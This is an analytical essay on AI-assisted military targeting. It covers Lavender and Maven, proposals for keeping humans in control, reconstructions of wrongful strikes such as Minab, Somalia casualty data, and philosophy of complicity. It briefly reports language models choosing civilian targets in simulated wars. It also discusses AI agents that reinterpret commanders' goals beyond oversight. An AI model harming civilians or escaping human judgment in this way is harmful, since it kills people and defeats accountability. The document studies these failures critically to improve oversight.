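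A *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald republished, supports parts of both accounts. Its sources said vetting a target from Lavender or from Habsora, the other Israeli recommendation system, took between three minutes and five hours, far longer than 20 seconds. But three people said Lavender gave each person a score for the likelihood of belonging to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. Two said that when the war began, the army started requiring only one human intelligence source, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no confirmation. Another source said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

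Kahn and colleagues cite the *Post* investigation to support their conclusion that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were likely incorrect, and that the real issue was how much uncertainty commanders accepted. The second conclusion is well supported. The first goes too far, because the same investigation includes testimony that soldiers sometimes skipped the checks, and confirming only that someone is male doesn't take three minutes.

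The military and the officers could both be telling the truth, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly consistent and asks whether anyone properly vetted the targets after the machine's initial screening. Logs of how long each analyst spent, what they opened and how many names they rejected would mostly answer that question. An army that wants others to trust its checks should keep such logs from the first day.

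The *Post* also found that analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but the reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. Even with longer checks, a commander could therefore mistake one algorithm's output for a human source and believe that the evidence was stronger than it was.

### Can approval remain the main safeguard?

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics agree on this more than on how to repair or replace approval.

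In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that the abilities that make AI agents attractive to armies also take the important judgments away from people. She is concerned with agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent could combine drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture of the battlefield. It would decide for itself when to send another sensor or ask a human, interpret conflicting evidence, break a commander's goal into smaller ones, and use its memory of earlier events to judge new ones.

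Davidovic's argument starts from a modest requirement that human judgment must be part of the explanation for a strike. A force usually hits one target rather than another because of the evidence about them and how someone interpreted it. If an agent selects and interprets that evidence, a person who approves the result contributes little to the explanation. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

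She also considers whether earlier or continuous human control could fill the gap. Developers and commanders make judgments before the agent starts, but it may reinterpret their goals so often that their intentions no longer explain the outcome. People could monitor it while it works, but she doubts that anyone could follow so many steps without another AI's help, and that AI would also have to interpret what it saw. She thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic, and she recommends new kinds of testing, limits that no language model can reinterpret, and less reliance on human approval as the main protection.

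The prosecutor example also suggests the best reply to Davidovic. The prosecutor went wrong because the police officer withheld the video, and a prosecutor with access to the whole file might have found it. Commanders have always relied on staff to select and summarise evidence, but they can still exercise judgment that matters if they can examine the evidence themselves. An officer with the drone's video can see the irrigation pipes, whatever label the software gave the lorry. Davidovic herself accepts that human engagement can reduce the risks of simpler object-recognition software.

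This reply works for a lorry, which a person can examine in one video. It works much less well if an agent concludes from 4,000 intercepted messages that a house is a command post, because nobody can read them all in 45 seconds. Her argument is therefore strongest for systems that draw conclusions from more evidence than a person can inspect. She found no public evidence that Lattice, the American command software, has a language model at its core. But according to the War on the Rocks essay that calculated 86 seconds per targeting decision, Maven was running Anthropic's language model Claude when it helped generate and rank targets in the war with Iran.

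The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a guest article by Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, argues that commanders should approve areas and systems because approving each attack is no longer practical. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the links to drones, and operators receive more targets than they can properly review. Carey writes that an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds only puts a human signature on the machine's judgment.

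He would move human responsibility to decisions that people can still make carefully. Experts would certify how well each system performs a given task. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and set a temporary limit on how much autonomy a machine may have there. A highly rated machine might be allowed to attack a certain type of target by itself in an empty field but need direct human control near a hospital. It would carry the map and a clock so it could follow the limits without a radio link. When the time ran out, it would switch to its most restrictive mode. After a wrong strike, investigators could ask who classified the cell, on what evidence, and whether the machine's rating was justified.

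Armies already use similar tools, such as no-fire areas and zones that open and close at set times. But a cell describes a place, and the decisive fact in the example was what one lorry was carrying. If a commander had classified the farmland as empty of civilians that morning, the two workers could have driven into it an hour later, and a certified system would have treated them as targets, with full permission to do so. Carey acknowledges that the main task is keeping the classifications right as the battle moves.

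His argument from jamming is also weaker for relay systems than for attack drones, because an attack drone that loses its link can still hit something, while a relay drone that can't send a message can't start a strike. If the relay drone can send a location, it may also be able to send a small picture, and there is time to look at it when the target is a parked lorry. A commander could use Carey's map to limit where the drone reports automatically and still have an officer approve each strike.

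The War on the Rocks essay accepts that existing reviews are too slow for AI targeting, but argues that armies should redesign them so that AI helps people check targets. Its boldest proposal is a permanent "red team", an AI that challenges each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a person decides. Other software could find similar past cases or warn that a strike would upset an ally. People would still make the judgments that no rule can settle. In the essay's example, someone must decide whether a lawful strike on an enemy commander is worth wrecking secret ceasefire talks.

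In the lorry example, such a program might have pointed out that farmers use long pipes and that the vehicle was parked beside a barn. For an officer with 45 seconds to decide, this could be more useful than a general order to be careful. The essay recognises that AI may narrow the options before a commander sees them, that people may defer to it, and that questioning its reasoning can use up the time it saved.

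The most serious difficulty is that the challenger may also be wrong in the cases where the report is wrong. Its failure to object would then make the officer more confident in a false report. Language models have also shown poor judgment about targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models, and all three models chose some civilian targets. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47. These models are now old, and they were playing governments at war, not reviewing someone else's target, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform as a critic.

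Before relying on an AI challenger, an army can test it with planted false reports. Some officers would review the reports with the challenger and others would review the same reports without it, all with the same 45 seconds. The planted reports should include some that the challenger also gets wrong, to show whether officers still look at the lorry when the challenger raises no objection.

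## Reconstructing a strike that killed the wrong people

Officials often describe a strike that killed the wrong people as a mistake. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) opens with three American examples, including the 2015 bombing of an Afghan hospital that killed 42 staff and patients. Officials who use the word are telling the public that nobody intended the deaths, but they leave out which message was wrong, who received it and who could have noticed the error. An investigator of a strike on a relayed location has to find out all three.

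### Building the timeline

The investigator starts by collecting every message that led to the strike, with its time, sender, recipient and exact content. For the farm lorry, the record might look like this (the times are invented).

| Time | Sender | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | Drone's software | Battle-management software | Position, "military vehicle", 0.86 |
| 14:02:10 | Battle-management software | Approving officer | Map symbol, label, score, proposed battery |
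| 14:06:40 | Approving officer | Battle-management software | Approval |
| 14:06:45 | Battle-management software | Battery commander | Coordinates and an order to fire |
| 14:09:00 | Battery | – | First shell |

The label and score are missing from the last message, so the battery commander never had them. The officer approved the strike four and a half minutes after the symbol appeared, but a record of the screen might show that the officer had the report open for only six seconds and spent the rest of the time on something else.

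The investigator needs the original messages, because "possible" can become "confirmed" in a summary written after the deaths. The clocks on the drone and at the firing battery also have to agree. If the drone's clock runs three minutes ahead, a warning the drone sent before the shot can appear to have been sent after it.

Even a detailed military log can be wrong about who was there. On 1 April 2018, an American task force watched live video of a pickup in Somalia and logged each time an "adult male" got in or out. The strike that followed killed a 22-year-old woman, Luul Dahir Mohamed, and her four-year-old daughter. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the military's inquiry found the task force had followed standard procedures and that the victims would probably never be identified. But Luul's brother had driven past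 the pickup that afternoon and seen them both in the passenger seat, and seven members of the family later spoke to the reporter in Mogadishu. An investigator who interviews only the people who watched the video will probably repeat their mistakes.

### The first error and the last chance to catch it

The investigator should next mark every message that was false or incomplete and find the earliest, which in the lorry's timeline is the label at 14:02. But the timeline begins when the drone sees the lorry, months after the developer trained the software on few loaded farm vehicles. The investigator should therefore keep working back through the decision map until the earlier steps look sound.

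The last person with a good chance to catch the error was the last one who had independent information and the time, competence and authority to stop the strike. The battery commander acted last but had only coordinates. The last good chance was the seven minutes before 14:09, when the drone supervisor could have opened the video and withdrawn the report. The approving officer had a weaker chance and could have asked the supervisor to look at the lorry. Whether that was realistic depends on whether the two could talk and how many other reports were waiting.

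### Whether each step made a difference

For each step, the investigator then asks whether the strike would still have happened if that step had been omitted or had gone differently, with everything else unchanged.

| What changes | Would the strike still have happened? |
|---|---|
| The commander sets the threshold at 0.90 | No, because the lorry scored 0.86 |
| The supervisor is watching this drone's video | Probably not |
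| The officer receives a clear picture of the pipes | Probably not |
| Another officer sees the same symbol and score | Probably |
| The software assigns a different battery | Almost certainly |

To test the software's role, the investigator can rerun the saved images through the same version with one setting changed. The investigator can test the officer's role by mixing the recorded screen with others and showing them to 20 officers who don't know that anyone died. If 18 of them approve the strike, the farm workers would probably have died even with a different officer.

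Changing one step at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose two officers each approve a strike that needs only one approval. Removing either approval alone does not prevent the strike, so neither appears to matter. The investigator has to remove both together to see that the strike depended on them.

A step that changed the outcome isn't necessarily blameworthy. The commander's choice of a 0.80 threshold was one cause of the deaths, but it may have been reasonable given the developer's test results.

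### Records a relay system must keep

The procedure only works if the system has saved the right material, so a reviewer should check before the system is used that it keeps:

- the original video or sensor data from before the first detection until after the strike, including the vehicles that the software did not report
- the software version, the alert threshold and the name of the person who set it
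- every message in its original form, with the times of sending and arrival
- what each person's screen displayed, what they opened and for how long
- every approval, refusal and stated doubt, including those in voice calls and text chats
- the source and date of any database entry about the target
- a mark on every target that software found, labelled or ranked, which stays with the target until the assessment after the strike

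The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student killed beside a parked car in Iraq in 2024, shows why the last item matters. A senior official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had said publicly that AI helped identify targets for that night's strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any stage of targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described. If the military couldn't tell whether it had used AI in this strike, it had little basis for ruling it out.

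The same article describes a partial solution. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's detections, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. A force could require that notice to stay with the target information all the way to the firing unit.

Storage is unlikely to stop a force from keeping these records. A day of video at 5 megabits a second takes up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Enemy jamming makes the video harder to send, and the card is lost if the drone is shot down, so each recipient should also save what arrives. A more serious objection is that people may stop typing their doubts into a chat if they expect an investigator to read them. A force can reduce this risk by using the records to find out what went wrong before using them to punish anyone.

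The unit that fired should not be able to edit or delete the records, and the force should keep them for many years. Shabibi notes that Maven's part in the 2019 attack on the farm labourers near Barisha became public only in 2026. Records are also useful only if someone opens an inquiry. Airwars counted at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the American-led coalition's war against Islamic State, while the coalition admitted 1,437 casualties, many of them in incidents Airwars had reported to it.

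### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles from about 5 a.m. until the attack at about 8:45. The drone carried a missile, but in this attack its crew acted as the finder, describing the vehicles by radio to a special forces team on the ground, whose commander approved the strike.

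The Army's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, could follow the messages closely because the military had recorded the crew's conversations. Video analysts in Florida watched the same pictures as the crew in Nevada and typed what they saw to the crew, who passed it on to the ground team. When the analysts reported children, members of the crew doubted it. Shortly before the attack, the crew told the ground team that there were 21 military-aged men, no women and two possible children, described as more like adolescents or teenagers. The vehicles were in fact carrying women and young children.

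The earliest error was probably the assumption that the convoy was coming to attack the soldiers. The assumption had some basis, because the vehicles were moving before dawn near an American operation, but it influenced how the crew interpreted everything else. The crew made the most damaging error when relaying the analysts' reports. McHale criticised the crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional, and found that command posts had failed to analyse the information they had.

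The ground commander had the last good chance to stop the attack, but knew about the convoy mainly from the crew's account. McHale found that the commander lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles and which way they were heading. A clear warning about women and children would probably have prevented the attack. Knowing where the vehicles were going might also have prevented it, and that did not require identifying anyone. The vehicles were about 12 km from the soldiers and driving away when the helicopters fired.

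A chain of human observers, not software, labelled these people as fighters. The fault was the same as with the lorry's drone, because the person who decided to strike received a conclusion from people who could see more. A direct link between the Florida analysts and the ground commander might have helped more than a better camera.

### Deir ez-Zor, 2016

On 17 September 2016, a coalition strike near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, killed Syrian army soldiers, whom the coalition did not intend to attack. Drones had monitored their positions for two days. The military's investigation, led by Brigadier General Richard Coe, traced the error to an early judgment that a vehicle belonged to Islamic State. Observers then took the people and positions around it to be Islamic State too. The soldiers wore a mixture of clothing without consistent uniforms, so observers saw little in the images that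 would make them reconsider.

Coe called this confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The two days of video came from similar cameras and went to people who already thought they knew the answer, so more watching mostly made them more confident.

There was one chance to correct the error before the attack and another during it. Coalition staff told Russia, Syria's ally, about the planned strikes in advance but gave the wrong location. Russian officers knew where Syrian troops were and might have objected if they had been given the correct location. During the attack, a Russian officer called the hotline between the two forces but chose to wait 27 minutes for the usual contact before reporting the error. In that time the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. It stopped within minutes of getting the report.

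The two missed chances differ under the but-for test. Giving the Russian officer's message to whoever answered the hotline could have prevented up to 15 strikes, but not the first ones. Giving the correct location might have prevented all 37. The drones' observers had made the first error, but neither missed chance to correct it involved the drones. An outside party with independent information could have corrected it, and the coalition already had a telephone line to that party.

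### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Other published death tolls are somewhat higher.

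The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so this account relies mainly on unnamed officials who described it. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No public version had appeared by 5 December. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to release it.

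The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but the building had been misidentified. The first error was the failure to update the target record after the site changed. The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

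In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database for developing targets, so a timeline of the strike would show no recipient for the analyst's remarks. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) adds that staff reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but no one updated the database.

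The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and MIDB is still the authoritative source under the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The *New York Times* reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery of the site. A newer record would not have helped unless someone had checked what the building was used for. Each target's record needs the date of that check, since the date of the last edit can be much more recent.

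Before the war, staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists once took hours, but Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. The government's demand for an overwhelming opening attack also left less time for final checks.

Several people could still have caught the error. Commanders can order *target vetting*, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, including new imagery and disagreements about what the site is. Central Command reportedly vetted targets before the war, but if it vetted the school, it didn't correct the record. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had also begun to review planned targets routinely, but the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of them from ten people to one, and nobody on it examined Minab.

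The officials' account suggests that the strike would very probably not have happened if the 2019 remark had reached the target database and someone had acted on it. The account gives less reason to think the civilian-harm team would have saved the school, because its review might have relied on the same database record. Checking the school's website would have been more independent than rereading the database.

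### What is known about AI at Minab

No public evidence shows that AI mistook the school for a military base. The wrong classification was already in the database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* correctly notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Lawfare attributes the problem to the Pentagon's target selection process, whether or not that process included AI.

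But AI was part of that process. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since people can rely on software for a check it was never supposed to make.

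The public record does not settle whether a model or a person moved the school up the list, what the screen displayed, or how long anyone looked at it. Military Times reports that Claude, the language model in Maven, also drafted legal justifications for strikes, but nothing published connects a particular output to the school. Maven's involvement is by itself weak evidence that the system caused the error, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

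Without Maven, planners using the same database could still have selected the school, because the naval arm of the Revolutionary Guard was high on their list. But they would probably have prepared fewer targets and might have spent longer on each. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. That fairly explains how the record became wrong, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why nobody caught the error, since the speed of the software and people's trust in it may both have mattered.

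### Strikes in Somalia after Maven

Individual cases can show how an error happened, but not whether a technology causes more deaths than it prevents. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (November 2026) tried to answer the second question with data on Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by American special forces. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. The analysis compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike and the changes can be calculated.

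| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.5 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the higher number of strikes. If the death rate per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The change in the last row is from roughly 9 harmful strikes out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four or five even if the underlying risk had not changed.

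Maven could still have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since its goals included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Around the same time, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without any AI.

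The comparison would be much stronger if it separated strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes did. Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it hard for outsiders to draw firm conclusions about AI's role. The analysis therefore supports the claims that deaths rose after Maven arrived and that there is no evidence Maven reduced them, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise.

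The software's early accuracy is also uncertain. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. The models may have done better in Somalia, because their developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but did not address the Somali figures. The published analysis includes no Pentagon response. US Africa Command's count was far lower than Airwars'. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the command still maintained that more than a decade of attacks in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, the woman and child in the pickup.

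### Whether better identification reduces civilian deaths

Better identification could plausibly reduce civilian casualties. In the Afghan analysis that Work cites, misidentification accounted for about half of them, so a perfect identifier could have prevented up to that share if commanders did not use it to attack more often. If deaths per strike fell by half while strikes rose to 2.4 times their previous number, as they did in Somalia, total deaths would still rise by 20 percent. A study that reports only accuracy, or only deaths per strike, would not show this increase.

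Measured benefits are much harder to find. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* presents AI only as a possible way to reduce civilian deaths, and includes the view that it can't replace professional judgment. In one of the few relevant comparisons, Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, studied classified data on air attacks in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. He found that drone attacks were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as attacks by crewed aircraft, although drone crews can usually watch for longer. This is a reason not to assume that more video makes strikes safer, but it isn't evidence that surveillance itself harms civilians, because the two kinds of aircraft may not have attacked similar targets and differences in training may explain part of the gap.

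The most promising recent evidence is about software that checks for reasons *not* to attack. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Nobody has published how many anomalies were real errors or how many errors the software missed. A check that uses only satellite images might also fail at a place like Minab, since Claude often marked the school as a target in Vals AI's satellite test. Comparing the target record with public maps and school websites would be a more independent check.

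Rules for approving strikes may matter as much as the technology. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025, which linked civilian casualties to the rules on who could authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders could accept. The investigation also found the largest share of casualties in night attacks, when a suspect is easier to find at home but relatives are more likely to be there too. These attacks can kill relatives even when the suspect has been correctly identified.

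To separate these effects, a military could introduce an AI check in some units before others, keep the approval rules the same, and count the strikes and civilian deaths in each group. Outside monitors would need to help count, because a force that relied on its own video in Somalia would not have counted Luul and her daughter.

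## Judging whether passing on a location counts as harming

A battery fired the shells that killed the two farm workers, aiming at a location that an unarmed drone had sent. An investigator can establish both facts without settling whether, morally, the people behind the drone killed the workers, helped the battery kill them, or only failed to prevent their deaths. The answer affects how strong a reason they needed for using the system and what they are accountable for afterwards.

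For this purpose, the drone is an instrument. It doesn't weigh reasons and can't answer for what it sends, so the question is whether the people who build, deploy and use it are doing harm. When a drone reports automatically, the person whose settings make it report is morally the sender. In the worked example, that is the commander. The use of a machine doesn't weaken the victims' complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Kamm argues that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can.

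### Doing, allowing and enabling

Many philosophers think that doing harm, such as pushing someone's head under water, is harder to justify than allowing it, such as refusing to throw a drowning person a life preserver. James Rachels challenged this with an example of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones arrives to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

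Warren Quinn argued that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how strong a reason an act needs, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less reason than a stranger does to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a stranger's. On Quinn's view, calling the drone's report "doing harm" means that the people behind it needed a stronger reason to send it, not that they were more wicked than someone who stood by.

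Philippa Foot divided the ways of being involved in a harm more finely. The examples in the table are variations on the lorry strike.

| Relation to the harm | What the person does | Example | Foot's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Starts the harmful sequence | A supervisor sends the lorry's location as a target | Doing |
| Sustaining | Keeps it going when it would have stopped | A technician repairs the radio link so that the fire order gets through | Doing |
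| Enabling | Removes a barrier that would have stopped it | An officer cancels a hold on the order to fire | Allowing |
| Forbearing to prevent | Does nothing to stop it | A supervisor leaves the drone's video unopened | Allowing |

In Foot's sense, a drone usually doesn't "enable" a strike, though people often say it does. Enabling removes a barrier to a harm that is already on its way. Nothing threatened the lorry before the drone reported it, so the report is closer to initiating the harm. Someone could answer that the battery's ignorance was a barrier and the report removed it. But that reasoning would excuse too many people, because pulling the trigger of many guns also works by removing a barrier, as Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out.

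Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a third category, between doing harm and allowing it. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, a survey-based study by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, supports the idea that ordinary moral judgment also separates the three. On this view, the officer who enables harm by canceling a hold needs a better reason than the supervisor who allows it by never opening the video.

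The supervisor's inaction may still be very serious. In *Individual Liability in War*, McMahan (2012) thinks that parents who let their child starve have allowed the child to die, not killed it, but that their duty as parents makes this the moral equivalent of murder. He also thinks a soldier's professional duty can bring allowing harm close to doing it. Watching the drone was the supervisor's job, so "I only failed to stop it" is a weak defence. A better defence is that the army had given the supervisor four drones to watch at once.

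Neither ignorance nor uncertainty turns doing harm into allowing it. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has still killed them, and so has a poisoner whose victim dies from a poison that had a 20 percent chance of failing. So the fact that the lorry looked like a launcher, or that the strike might not have happened, doesn't show that the sender merely allowed the harm. But unlike the poisoning, the strike also depended on another person's decision.

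### When someone else decides in between

Alan Gewirth argued in 1981 that a later person's decision can remove an earlier person's responsibility completely. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) describes his example of terrorists who threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. If Abrams refuses and the terrorists carry out their threat, Gewirth holds the terrorists, not Abrams, responsible for the deaths. His "principle of the intervening action" applies when the later person knows the relevant circumstances and causes the harm intentionally or recklessly.

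The principle seems too broad. Pomona College notes that it applies to all actions, even those that involve nobody's rights. If the terrorists had demanded only Abrams's bicycle and he had refused to hand it over, the principle would still clear him of all responsibility for what happened to the city, which is hard to believe.

Even if we accept the principle, it doesn't clear the sender in the lorry strike. The approving officer knew that shells would probably kill whoever was in the vehicle, but had only a symbol, a label and a score, and so didn't know the fact that made the strike wrong, which was that the vehicle was a farm lorry. A defender of the principle could reply that the officer was reckless to approve the strike knowing that no picture had arrived. But the commander knew about the missing pictures too. If the officer's recklessness were enough to clear the commander, an army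 could relieve its commanders of responsibility by appointing reckless officers.

The argument is much stronger if the officer knows the facts. Suppose the drone had sent a clear picture of the pipes with a warning that the vehicle was probably a farm lorry, and the officer had ordered the strike to raise the day's count of targets. The picture and warning would have given the officer a good reason not to fire, and most people would blame the officer.

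A more modest view is that each later step weakens an earlier person's connection to the harm. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) discusses Michael Moore's argument that causation weakens as it passes through more events. But if the army added five more officers who all approved strikes based on the same symbol, the commander's connection to the deaths would be weaker on this view, even though the farm workers would be no safer.

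What the sender could foresee explains these cases better than the number of steps does. If an officer examines the video and rejects 70 percent of false reports, the sender can rely somewhat on that check. If the officer approves 95 percent of all reports, the sender can predict that a false report will almost certainly lead to a strike, even though the officer is free to reject it.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner reaches a similar conclusion by considering causation. When someone pays a hitman, the victim's death is a consequence of the payment, even though the hitman could have changed his mind. Gardner thinks only an abnormal later event breaks the causal connection. It would be abnormal for a battery commander to use the coordinates to shell a personal rival, but not for an officer who approves nearly everything to approve a strike, since the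 sender expects that.

If the drone's report makes a gun fire automatically, no later person decides anything, so whoever connected the two machines and switched them on can't use Gewirth's principle to shift responsibility to someone else. Quinn describes a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run in order to reach a destination. Quinn says the passenger kills that person, because the train is acting as the passenger's agent. The same reasoning covers a commander who leaves the gun running because it is doing what the commander wants.

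Quinn holds that a second passenger, who has some other reason for not stopping the train and wouldn't mind if someone else stopped it, only lets the person die. A supervisor who is too busy to veto a shot in time resembles this passenger. It is not settled how far such comparisons apply. Fiona Woollard argues that applying the distinction to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

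### Three accounts of complicity

Someone who did not do the harm can still be *complicit*, meaning they share in another person's wrong. Courts have their own tests for aiding and abetting, but moral accounts differ over what connects an accomplice to the wrong.

Under Christopher Kutz's principle in *Complicity* (2000), quoted in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part with others in causing it, whatever difference they individually made. An airman who helped to bomb Dresden may not have changed the number of deaths, but he is still connected to those deaths in a way that someone who stayed at home in Iowa is not.

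On this account, the commander, the drone supervisor, the approving officer and the battery crew are all responsible for the lorry strike, because they were all taking part in a hunt for rocket launchers. A factory worker who made the drone's camera for general sale was not taking part in the hunt. Nobody in the hunt was trying to kill farm workers, which is a problem for this account. Kutz raises a similar problem with a robbery in which a guard dies and the driver knew about the robbery but not that the target was a bank. The lorry case is easier in one respect, since everyone who shells locations they can't see knows that some will be wrong.

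Gardner holds that an accomplice must contribute causally to a wrong, and does so through the principal, the person who commits it directly. He also thinks that nobody can kill by contributing to a killing that someone else commits. The people who fired the shells therefore killed the farm workers, and everyone before them contributed to that killing. This seems unfair to the battery crew, who had the least information of anyone, but Gardner accepts that a killer may be entirely faultless, so calling them killers does not settle whether they deserve blame. If the gun fires by itself, there is no other killer, so the person who set it going may be the killer rather than a contributor.

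Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, grade a helper's involvement in a wrong by four factors: how bad the main wrong is, how far the helper is responsible for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. In their view, knowingly contributing to the wrong is enough to make the helper complicit, even if the helper doesn't share that purpose or join in the act.

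A commander might keep using the drone after learning that two-thirds of its reports are false and that the officers approve nearly every report. The resulting deaths are a grave harm, the commander contributes to them knowingly, and the strikes wouldn't happen without the reports. Only the last factor is low, because the commander doesn't want farm workers to die. On this account, that reduces the commander's blame but doesn't remove the complicity.

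The accounts differ on a satellite company that sells the army its radio link, knows that the army uses it for careless strikes, and takes no interest in the war. Kutz's principle probably doesn't cover the company, which sells a service but doesn't take part in the hunt. Lepora and Goodin would count it as complicit because it knows what it is helping the army do. Gardner would ask whether the link helped, and what justification the company has for supplying it.

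All three accounts fit badly when the person who knows about the danger comes early in the chain. Suppose the developer knew that the software mistook loaded farm lorries for rocket launchers and hid this from the army. The officer, who relied on false assurances, may have done little wrong, so there is little wrongdoing for the developer to share in. The developer is better described as committing a separate and more serious wrong by concealing a danger to people's lives.

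### When another sensor would have sent the same location

Suppose a second drone was watching the barn and would have sent the same false report ten seconds later. The farm workers would have died even if the first drone had sent nothing. Whoever sent the first drone might conclude that its report made no difference and needs no defence.

A backup drone does not excuse the people behind the report that the battery actually used, as Frances Howard-Snyder's example of two assassins shows. Sassan shoots Victor while Baxter waits across the street, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Sassan plainly killed Victor, even though Victor would have died either way.

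Gardner discusses the arms dealer who says that someone else would have sold the weapons anyway. He replies that preventing other wrongs can justify a person's own wrong only if the person acted in order to prevent them. A commander could therefore defend choosing the first drone by pointing out that the second had a worse camera and sent more false reports, but only if that was the reason for the choice. The defence would fail if the commander had not thought about the second drone until after the deaths.

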